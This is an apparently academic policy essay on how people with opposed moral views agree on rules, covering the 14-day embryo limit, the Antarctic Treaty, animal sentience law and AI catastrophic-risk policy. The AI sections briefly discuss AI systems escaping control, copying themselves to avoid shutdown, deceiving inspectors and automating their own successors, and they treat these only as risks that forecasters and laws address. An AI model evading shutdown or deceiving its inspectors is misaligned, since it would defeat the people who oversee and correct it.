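Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978. Researchers then wanted to experiment on human embryos outside the body and destroy them afterwards. Some people called this murder, while others thought that an embryo a few days old had no more moral status than any other human cells. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow.

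The committee's 1984 report addressed "how it is right to treat the human embryo" and left aside the meaning of "life" and "personhood", according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body. The committee concluded that an embryo deserves some, but not absolute, legal protection and recommended that licensed researchers keep embryos for no more than 14 days.

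The members had biological reasons for stopping at about that point. An embryo of that age has no nervous system, so it can't feel pain. It can also still split into twins, so some people thought it was not yet one definite individual. Twinning is possible until about day 15, when a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. The members made clear that they did not think an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on that day.

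Warnock (2017) explained why her committee limited embryo research by a number of days rather than a stage of development. Under a limit based on stage, a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. With a limit in days, "everyone can count up to 14", and inspectors can check a laboratory's records. She admitted that the number was partly arbitrary and that the committee could have chosen a slightly different one.

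Parliament used both the primitive streak and a number of days. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, no licence can authorise anyone to keep an embryo after the streak appears. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time in the freezer, whatever the embryo looks like. Legislators could justify the limit by pointing to the streak, and inspectors could check compliance by counting days. A new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), would license and inspect the laboratories.

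People could accept this limit for different reasons. It suits both someone who thinks moral status depends on the capacity to feel and someone who thinks it depends on being a definite individual. Many Islamic commentators believe the soul enters the embryo at least 40 days after fertilisation, so they can accept the limit too. But people who thought an embryo had full moral status from conception had no such reason. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The rule was an incompletely theorized agreement among its supporters, though at best a compromise for these opponents.

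The fixed number of days must have helped the proposal get through Parliament, because scientists could promise to stop at a definite point. Warnock told the newsletter BioNews that it was the only reason the proposal got through, but this is probably too strong, because the number had not been enough in 1985. Her report, with the number in it, was already public that February, when members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill ran out of time, scientists and patients campaigned for five years, and in 1990 members voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

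### When scientists reached the limit

For most of its history, the 14-day rule forbade something nobody could do. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, the legal scholar Henry Greely (2022) wrote that no one had known how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks and then destroyed them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out in a June 2026 briefing that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it.

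Warnock recognised that opponents of embryo research could now argue that her limit had survived only because no researcher had the technique to exceed it. She believed scientists could learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days. But she wanted to keep the limit for the time being, for reasons she described as entirely political. She feared that an extension would look like the slippery slope opponents had always predicted, and that Parliament might then undo the progress made since 1990.

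Her side has been losing that argument among experts. In 2017, a Nuffield Council on Bioethics workshop found no strong grounds for reviewing the limit. By November 2024, the HFEA had decided to recommend allowing research up to 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, explained that researchers would have to justify the length of each project beyond day 14 (*HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*). On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) finished its review and recommended a maximum of 30 days, with the HFEA enforcing a limit for each project as a condition of its licence. But the legal limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change the Act.

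The case for a later limit rests on its usefulness to research, not on the reasons given for the original limit. Greely proposed setting the limit by when research most needs embryos, which is the first four or five weeks, because scientists can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos that young. The Nuffield Council wants researchers to be able to study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The reasons that led people to accept the same rule in 1990 now lead to different ones. Those who accepted 14 days because such an embryo can't feel anything may well accept 30, since few scientists think an embryo can feel at that age either, but those who accepted it because the embryo was not yet an individual can't say the same at 30 days.

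The Warnock committee also gave the embryo a "special status", a phrase that Parliament left out of the Act. The HFEA considers research after 14 days consistent with that status, and argues that if research is lawful, scientists should learn as much as they can from every precious embryo. An opponent could as easily infer from the phrase that scientists should leave embryos alone. If Parliament had enacted the phrase without the 14-day limit, the phrase would hardly have constrained anyone.

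Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, doubts that even the numerical limit had much effect. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggested that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a symbol of what the public would accept. She also objected that the public learns about the benefits of longer research from the scientists who stand to gain from it. Her doubt about the rule is convincing for the years before 2016. But since then, British researchers have kept to a limit they could probably have exceeded, and Parliament has kept it despite their requests to extend it.

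Scientists have learned to grow structures from stem cells that resemble embryos but do not come from an egg and a sperm. These embryo models fall outside the Act, so the 14-day limit doesn't apply to them. If a model becomes nearly identical to an embryo, legislators will have to decide whether they were protecting embryos for what they are like or for where they came from, which the Warnock committee never had to do. This fits Dworkin's account, in which a new case can force people back up to a question they had avoided.

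### Territorial claims in Antarctica

In February 1952, Argentine troops fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claimed that area. Australia, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed other parts of the continent. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1955 Britain tried to settle ownership by taking Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice, but neither would accept the court's jurisdiction.

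Four years later, these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty. Article IV deals with the claims through a without-prejudice clause, which neither supports nor weakens any party's position on a disputed question. Under the article's first paragraph, a country with a claim does not give it up by joining. A country with grounds for a future claim, such as the United States, keeps those grounds. A country that rejects another country's claim may go on rejecting it.

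The second paragraph, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *The Antarctic Treaty Text*, does more to change how governments behave. Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Under international law, a country can strengthen its claim to land by openly governing it and weaken it by letting a rival govern there without protest. Before the treaty, a rival's weather station threatened a government's claim, so the government had reason to protest or build its own station nearby. Under Article IV, the station has no legal effect on the claim, so the government can leave it alone.

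This let the parties agree to rules that would otherwise have looked like concessions. They open all their stations in Antarctica to inspection at any time, and Argentina can let in a British inspector without admitting that Britain owns anything there. They also share their scientific results, and they may not hold military exercises or set off nuclear explosions there. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while it was resisting American demands for inspections on its own soil.

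The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961 and had 56 parties by 2023 (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013) reported that no claimant had renounced its claim, but none had directly challenged Antarctica's international status.

Governments still act as though the Antarctic claims might matter one day. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where in January 1978 she gave birth to Emilio Palma, the first person known to have been born on the continent. Under Article IV, the birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim. In 2004, Australia sent a UN commission the limits of its seabed. It included the seabed off its Antarctic claim but asked the commission not to consider that part for the time being, which kept the claim on record and avoided a dispute with the other parties.

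Mining would be much harder to govern than research while the ownership of Antarctica is unsettled. Scientists can study a glacier without knowing who owns it, but a mining company needs someone to grant the licence and collect the royalties, normally the owner. Governments negotiated a convention to regulate Antarctic mining in 1988. Australia and France refused to join it, and in 1991 the parties banned mining instead. From 2048, any party with a vote can call a conference to review the ban. The ban stays in place unless the parties agree on binding rules to replace it, though people often mistakenly say it expires in 2048.

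A serious crime could also reopen the question of ownership. The treaty assigns jurisdiction over inspectors, exchange scientists and their staff, but not over anyone else. If a tourist killed another tourist on land that two countries claim, both countries might try to prosecute, and a third might deny that either had the right.

### Octopuses, crabs and proportionate precautions

Sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, is hard to establish in an animal very different from a human. European Union law required governments to pay regard to the welfare of animals "as sentient beings". That duty lapsed in Britain when it left the Union, and in 2021 the government introduced a bill to replace it. The bill covered only vertebrates, so it included goldfish but not octopuses.

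Ministers had asked a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to review the evidence on cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, prawns and their relatives). Because there was no accepted theory of consciousness, the team used eight criteria that people with different theories could treat as evidence. Some concern the body, such as whether an animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and whether these connect to brain regions that combine information. Others concern behaviour, such as whether an injured animal seeks out a painkiller.

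The biologist Robyn Crook tested octopuses for signs of pain. She injected acid into an arm, and the animals afterwards avoided the chamber where they had received the injection. They came to prefer a chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses showed no such preference. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs abandoned a less desirable kind of shell more readily than a good one, so they seemed to be weighing the shock against the value of the shell, which a simple reflex would not explain. Neither experiment proves that the animals feel pain, since a sceptic can say that an unfeeling brain could make the same choices.

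Birch and his colleagues' *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021) expressed high confidence that octopuses met seven of the eight criteria and that true crabs met five. It found less evidence for many other species, often because few people had studied them, but recommended that the law cover all cephalopods and decapods. Ministers amended the bill, and Parliament passed it as the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. As with the primitive streak, Parliament dealt with uncertainty by writing a definition. Under the Act, a prawn counts as a sentient animal whatever biologists later discover. Ministers can add other invertebrates without a new act.

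The Act requires very little. It created the Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals. The responsible minister must respond to Parliament within three months but doesn't have to change the policy. The government promised the fishing and restaurant industries that the Act would not affect existing practices, and cooks could go on boiling lobsters alive. It was December 2025 before the government promised guidance that this was not an acceptable way to kill them.

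Birch set out a more demanding procedure in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which people of nearly every religion and moral philosophy accept. He then asks whether an animal is a "sentience candidate". An animal qualifies only if there is enough evidence to make its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough to identify what might harm it and design precautions. Nobody has to be convinced that the animal is sentient or agree on a probability.

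Once an animal qualifies, Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to hear the evidence from experts, then discuss and decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. The panel asks whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than it needs to be, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. If the risk comes from boiling crabs alive, for example, a panel might find that advising cooks to work quickly is inadequate and that banning crab from menus goes further than necessary. It might then choose to require cooks to stun the crab first.

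People can still disagree about what is "proportionate". How much a restaurant should pay to spare a crab possible pain depends partly on how likely the pain is and how much it matters, and a vegan and a fisherman will usually disagree about both. Birch argues that a fair procedure can produce a decision they both accept as legitimate, even if one of them thinks it wrong. That is plausible for the people on a citizens' panel, but the crab has no say. Britain has not really tested the procedure either, since ministers settled the scope of the 2022 Act without such a panel.

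### How the devices differ

A numerical limit is easy to enforce, and people who would have chosen slightly different numbers can all accept it. But it is hard to change. Because 14 days is partly arbitrary, someone who accepts 16 has no obvious reason to refuse 18, which is why Warnock wanted a fixed limit to prevent gradual extension.

A without-prejudice clause works well in Antarctica because the land will still be there when the treaty ends, so Argentina loses nothing by waiting to press its claim. The same clause would be little use for an embryo. A law could declare that destroying embryos in research is without prejudice to their moral status, and opponents would keep their arguments, but if they turned out to be right, the embryos would already have been destroyed. This is a serious limitation in disputes about moral status, because the clause preserves each side's position without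 protecting the being they disagree about.

A standing expert body can respond to new evidence without waiting for Parliament, but it may have very little power. The HFEA can refuse a licence, whereas the Animal Sentience Committee can only ask questions. Experts also can't settle the moral part of the dispute by knowing more biology. When the HFEA recommended a 28-day limit, it was partly judging what embryos deserve, and its members have no special authority on that.

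A review date lets people reopen a rule without seeming to break a promise. Under the Antarctic Treaty, any party with a vote could call a review conference once the treaty had been in force for 30 years. That date came in 1991, and no party asked for a conference. The 14-day rule on embryo research had no review date, so scientists who wanted a longer limit had to demand it, and opponents could present the demand as proof that scientists would never be satisfied. A review date might have made the discussion calmer, but it would also have given people who wanted to ban the research a regular opportunity to try.

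### Good design or low cost?

These agreements have lasted in good part because they have demanded little. The embryo rule did not limit anyone's experiments until 2016, nobody has had a profitable mine to open in Antarctica, and the Sentience Act requires ministers to do little more than reply to letters from the committee it created. None of the agreements has yet been tested by a long period in which a powerful party would gain a lot by breaking it.

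But the Antarctic Treaty was easy for governments to accept partly because it was well designed. Before 1959, they paid for stations and naval patrols that they needed mainly to keep up with their rivals, and Article IV removed much of the reason for that spending. The 14-day rule shows a different benefit of agreeing on a limit before it restricts anyone. By the time scientists could reach the limit, Britain had a regulator with 25 years of experience, and many other countries had adopted the same limit. Introducing the rule in 2016 would probably have been much harder, because it would have restricted research that laboratories could already do.

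These are also famous agreements that lasted, and choosing them makes such agreements look more reliable than they are. The same methods have failed elsewhere. An American ethics board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock. Federal rules allowed the government to fund IVF research only if the board had reviewed it, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it. For more than a decade the government funded no such research, while private clinics had no federal limit on how long they could keep an embryo.

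In 1971 Britain and Argentina agreed on air services and travel documents for Falkland Islanders, with a without-prejudice clause much like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty to protect both countries' claims to the islands. Argentina invaded in 1982. The fighting did not spread to the area covered by the Antarctic Treaty, where the two governments had the same kind of dispute and nearly the same clause. The outcomes probably differed because the Falklands had inhabitants who wanted to stay British, and because of politics in Buenos Aires. Nobody has counted how many agreements of this kind failed, so these examples can show how the devices work but not how often they succeed.

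An agreement can also last a long time without being a good one. In 1820 the US Congress banned slavery in the western territories north of 36 degrees 30 minutes, except in Missouri. Like the 14-day limit, the boundary was a clear number that people with opposed moral views could accept. It lasted 34 years, until Congress repealed it in 1854. Throughout that time slavery remained legal south of the line, and the people enslaved there had no part in the agreement.

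## When can people who disagree about catastrophic risk support the same rule?

Some people who work on AI policy study harms that AI already causes, such as hiring software that marks down women's applications. Others worry more about future systems that might escape human control. The two groups want the attention of the same officials, and some people in each think the other is a distraction.

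In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the groups use incompletely theorized agreements to cooperate on particular policies while still disagreeing about what matters most. They thought officials would listen more to a united group than to several quarrelling ones. In one of their examples, scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and probably lost a chance to shape policy. We can't tell from a few chosen cases how much unity helps, but it plausibly helps somewhat.

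Stix and Maas set two conditions for such an agreement. The disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody will settle it soon or because the parties lack time to argue it through. The parties must also share a practical problem that needs urgent action.

### Four areas for cooperation

They suggested four areas where both conditions might hold. Researchers could agree to think harder about misuse before they publish, whether they worry that criminals might exploit a language model today or that open publication might later spread something far more dangerous. Activists and lawyers with both kinds of concern were already working together on limits to military AI. Both groups could also support measures against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that can't tell what is true will handle any problem badly.

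The fourth area was opaque systems that steer what people see and believe. Someone concerned with the present may want limits on these systems because companies could use them to manipulate customers, while someone concerned with the distant future may want limits because a government could use them to make its own values permanent.

These are subjects on which people might agree, but not yet rules. On publication, for instance, a researcher who studies bias may want companies to release their models so outsiders can examine them, while a colleague who fears catastrophe may want companies to keep the same models private. Both can sign a call for "precaution" and still disagree about whether to release the models.

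Stix and Maas saw the danger of agreeing only on a principle. They distinguished a policy, such as a certification scheme that specifies safety tests, from the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which hardly constrains anyone. If the groups agreed only on the principle, they would have stopped arguing about their differences without getting a policy in return.

Even an agreement on a concrete policy can fail when a new case comes up. Suppose both groups support a law that makes companies test whether their models help people commit fraud. A company then builds a model that passes the test but can also do most of the work of designing its successor. One group wants to stop the company, and the other sees no reason to. The agreement doesn't settle their dispute because they never discussed such a case.

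Stix and Maas also described these agreements as a stopgap. If the groups settle quickly on one policy, they may cut short a discussion that would have led them both to prefer another. Anyone who calls for such an agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. Stix and Maas acknowledged this assumption and thought most scholars in the field shared it.

### The break-even probability

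Some simple arithmetic shows which rules people can support together when they disagree about the risk. Suppose someone thinks that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A rule would cut the probability by a fraction *r*, from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*), so it would reduce the expected loss by *prL*. The rule costs *C*. It also has side benefits *B*, which people receive whether or not a catastrophe was ever coming. The rule is worth adopting when

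*prL* + *B* > *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *B*)/(*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost. People who disagree about *p* can still agree on the rule as long as their estimates are on the same side of it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose *L* is $1 trillion and *r* is 1 percent, so *rL* is $10 billion, and there are no side benefits. A rule that makes a few companies report serious accidents might cost $10 million, which gives a break-even probability of 0.1 percent. A rule that makes them delay their most powerful models might cost $2 billion, which gives 20 percent. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent and a worried person who puts it at 25 percent will both support the reporting rule, although their estimates differ by a factor of 50, but only the worried person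 will support the delay.

| Cost *C* | Side benefits *B* | Break-even probability | Sceptic (0.5%) | Worried person (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | Supports | Supports |
| 2,000 | 0 | 20% | Opposes | Supports |
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 0.4% | Supports | Supports |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% | Supports | Supports |
| 5,000 | 0 | 50% | Opposes | Opposes |

Side benefits can persuade a sceptic to support an expensive rule. If *B* is at least as large as *C*, the estimate of *p* does not matter, and even someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible has no reason to object. Stix and Maas were looking for roughly this in their four areas. A law against AI-generated disinformation might be worth having to protect next year's election, whatever its effect on the distant future.

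The two people can also agree to reject a rule. If the delay costs 5,000, it isn't worth it even at 25 percent, so someone can worry about AI and still oppose some measures against it.

But cheap rules usually leave most of the danger in place. If *r* is 1 percent, the reporting rule lowers the worried person's estimate from 25 percent to 24.75 percent. She has good reason to vote for it, but afterwards she will have almost as much reason to be frightened as she did before. She will think most of the work is still to be done, even if the sceptic considers the matter closed.

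### Disputes about effects and costs

The example assumes that both people agree about everything except *p*. In practice they may disagree just as much about *r*, and the person who is more worried about AI may then be the one who rejects a safety rule. Suppose she expects advanced AI systems to deceive anyone who inspects them, and so thinks an inspection rule would cut the risk by only 0.001 percent. With her estimate of *p* at 25 percent, the rule is worth 2.5 to her, so she rejects it at a cost of 10. The sceptic, who thinks inspections work and still puts *r* at 1 percent, values the same rule at 50 and accepts it.

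A rule may also backfire. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that overly strict regulation could push AI development into countries with less oversight. If someone thinks a rule is as likely to raise the risk by 1 percent as to lower it by 1 percent, its expected effect on risk is zero, so no value of *p* will justify even a small burden. If she thinks it will raise the risk on balance, a higher estimate of *p* makes her oppose it more strongly. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent can therefore disagree about a proposed ban.

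The formula also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. Suppose a company would pay the whole cost of 10 but suffer only a thousandth of the loss in a catastrophe. Its own break-even probability is 100 percent, so it would break even only if it were certain of the catastrophe. Its managers might share the public's estimate of the risk and still lobby against the rule. For the same reason, a large *B* is less useful than it looks. If a company gained more from a precaution than it paid, it would probably take the precaution without a law, so the rules left for legislators are mostly those that benefit someone else.

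Winter and Bullock try to avoid this conflict by choosing measures that taxpayers would pay for. They want governments to collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers and learn to test powerful models, so that they can regulate competently if they need to. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, and argue that optimists and pessimists should both support building this capacity even if they would use it differently.

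This is a sensible place to look for agreement, but it is not quite neutral. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within about ten years and will eventually need some governing, and a firm sceptic accepts neither. She may also object that a government equipped to restrict AI will be tempted to do so without good reason. People who disagree about how officials would use this power therefore have some reason to disagree about creating it.

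A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One forecaster may say 5 percent after years of study, and another because she has no idea and 5 percent sounds cautious. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the risk. The two forecasters have the same break-even point, but the second has more reason to pay for research before she supports anything expensive.

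### How far apart are the estimates?

If people could settle the value of *p* by talking it over, they would have less need for rules they can support without agreeing on it. So it matters whether the disagreement is intractable, as Stix and Maas's first condition requires.

AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophic risk. A 2023 survey asked them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. For the researchers who answered 0, a rule against catastrophe is worth adopting only if its other benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

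Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and most gave similar answers. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. He thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. An official who asked a chatbot could wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

The best evidence on whether argument can narrow the gap comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The other two sceptics and all 11 worried participants were experts on the subject. For eight weeks, participants read background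 material, argued online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried participants hardly changed their estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

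The organisers also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents.

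Most of the disagreement was about later events. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. The groups' estimates of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which also included large falls in population or well-being, were fairly close, at 30 and 40 percent. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

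The experiment was small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from it how a typical legislator would respond to the arguments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it, also helped find the worried participants. But the participants were informed and worked hard to understand each other, and a parliamentary committee is unlikely to do better in eight weeks.

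### What newer forecasts have changed

Experience may persuade people where argument did not. In a larger tournament in 2022, the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict many events, and it has since checked their forecasts on 38 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts an 8.6 percent chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts for the following months, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress the most.

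The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The results therefore don't show that the worried people were right. Someone can also underestimate the speed of AI progress without underestimating its danger. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century and still thought humanity would almost certainly survive it.

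Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on how important AI will be. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

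A later round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the answers depend heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the invented example above, either figure justifies the reporting rule but not the delay, so an expert with these estimates could decide about both rules without knowing how fast AI will advance.

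The same survey suggests that people can agree on urgency without agreeing about extinction. Respondents also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62 percent likely by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both thought that if it happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Someone who dismisses the risk of human extinction can still value a rule's side benefit of helping to prevent accidents on that scale.

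The most worried people have meanwhile become more worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as predicting that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calling for a pause in development. The median expert in the June survey gave a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. These views are clearly far apart, though they can't be compared exactly because a takeover and a mass killing are different events. Some of the disagreement may disappear as AI develops, but legislators who have to vote before then should treat the disagreement as one they can't resolve.

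### The common ground between two rival forecasts

In April 2025, two widely read works described very different futures. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research, improves very quickly and soon far exceeds human abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread more gradually, as electricity did, and that people could stay in control of it without drastic policies. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why a middle ground between the two was still hard to find.

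Two months later, they published a list of 11 points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The list grew out of a workshop where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

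Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* includes several points of agreement on policy. It says that the law should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine systems during and after training. It supports stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It opposes giving AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions for now. It also says that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

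Each side could support these measures for its own reasons. Kokotajlo could want audits because he feared that a company would lose control of a system far more intelligent than its staff. Narayanan could want them because transparency helps people manage any powerful technology. These agreements are more definite than a call for responsible AI, but they still leave a lot open, including what an auditor should be able to do about a dangerous system. Those powers might impose large costs on a company.

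They also disagreed about *r*. All accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that other ways of controlling AI would help manage the consequences. The *AI 2027* team agreed for weaker systems but expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. So both sides could support research on these controls today while disagreeing about whether anyone could rely on them later.

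The agreement also depended on theory, because it rested partly on a shared forecast. All the authors expected that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* authors said they only barely agreed. But as long as they thought there were a few years left, they had some reason to put audits and disclosure first.

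That forecast lasted about a year. In November 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

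Narayanan had not moved nearly as far. In July, he wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that his framework was still correct unless a sudden break occurred, such as AI systems improving themselves without human help. He later wrote that Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI was doing did not show that such a break was close.

This is the brittleness that Stix and Maas described. Nobody had to give up the shared policies, since a person who wants a pause can still want audits. But Lifland and his colleagues had come to think those policies were far too little, and the original agreement did not cover what to do next.

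Both sides may still be able to support another rule, a law requiring people to keep a real part in AI research. Narayanan thinks it is good that this research still depends on people, because they have chances to notice problems and step in. A fully automated process, in which AI systems design their successors with no human involved, could remove those chances, and he thinks it would be better to regulate that process than the amount of computing power a company uses. Lifland and his colleagues fear the same process because they expect the systems running it to have the wrong goals. In Narayanan's view, the law would restrict companies little, since he expects them to need people anyway. The 14-day limit on embryo research likewise restricted scientists little before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long.

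The companies would see the burden differently, because OpenAI and Anthropic are openly trying to automate their own research. Legislators would also have to define a "real part". Companies hand their research over to AI one task at a time, and no single step is as easy to recognise as the fourteenth day.

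## How do laws and company policies address catastrophic risk without saying how likely it is?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, and the European Union's AI Act also covers it. None of these laws gives a probability of catastrophe. Legislators who disagree about that probability can vote for the same law, because the laws mostly require actions that an official can check without estimating it, such as publishing a document or reporting an accident on time.

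California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators soon rewrote it to be more like California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027, though SB 315's most demanding duties don't begin until 2028.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

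*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definition.

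People who expect human extinction and people who think it is science fiction can use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The definition has no upper limit, so it includes extinction, but it also covers smaller disasters that skeptics can imagine, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 patients.

The number 50 is partly arbitrary, like the 14-day limit on embryo research. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and a legislator who preferred 100 could easily accept 50. The words "single incident" are less neutral. If a model contributed to 200 deaths one at a time, they would not count as a catastrophe under this law, and neither would discrimination by hiring software, however widespread. The definition suits people who worry about sudden disasters,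 while those who worry more about everyday harms have to rely on other laws.

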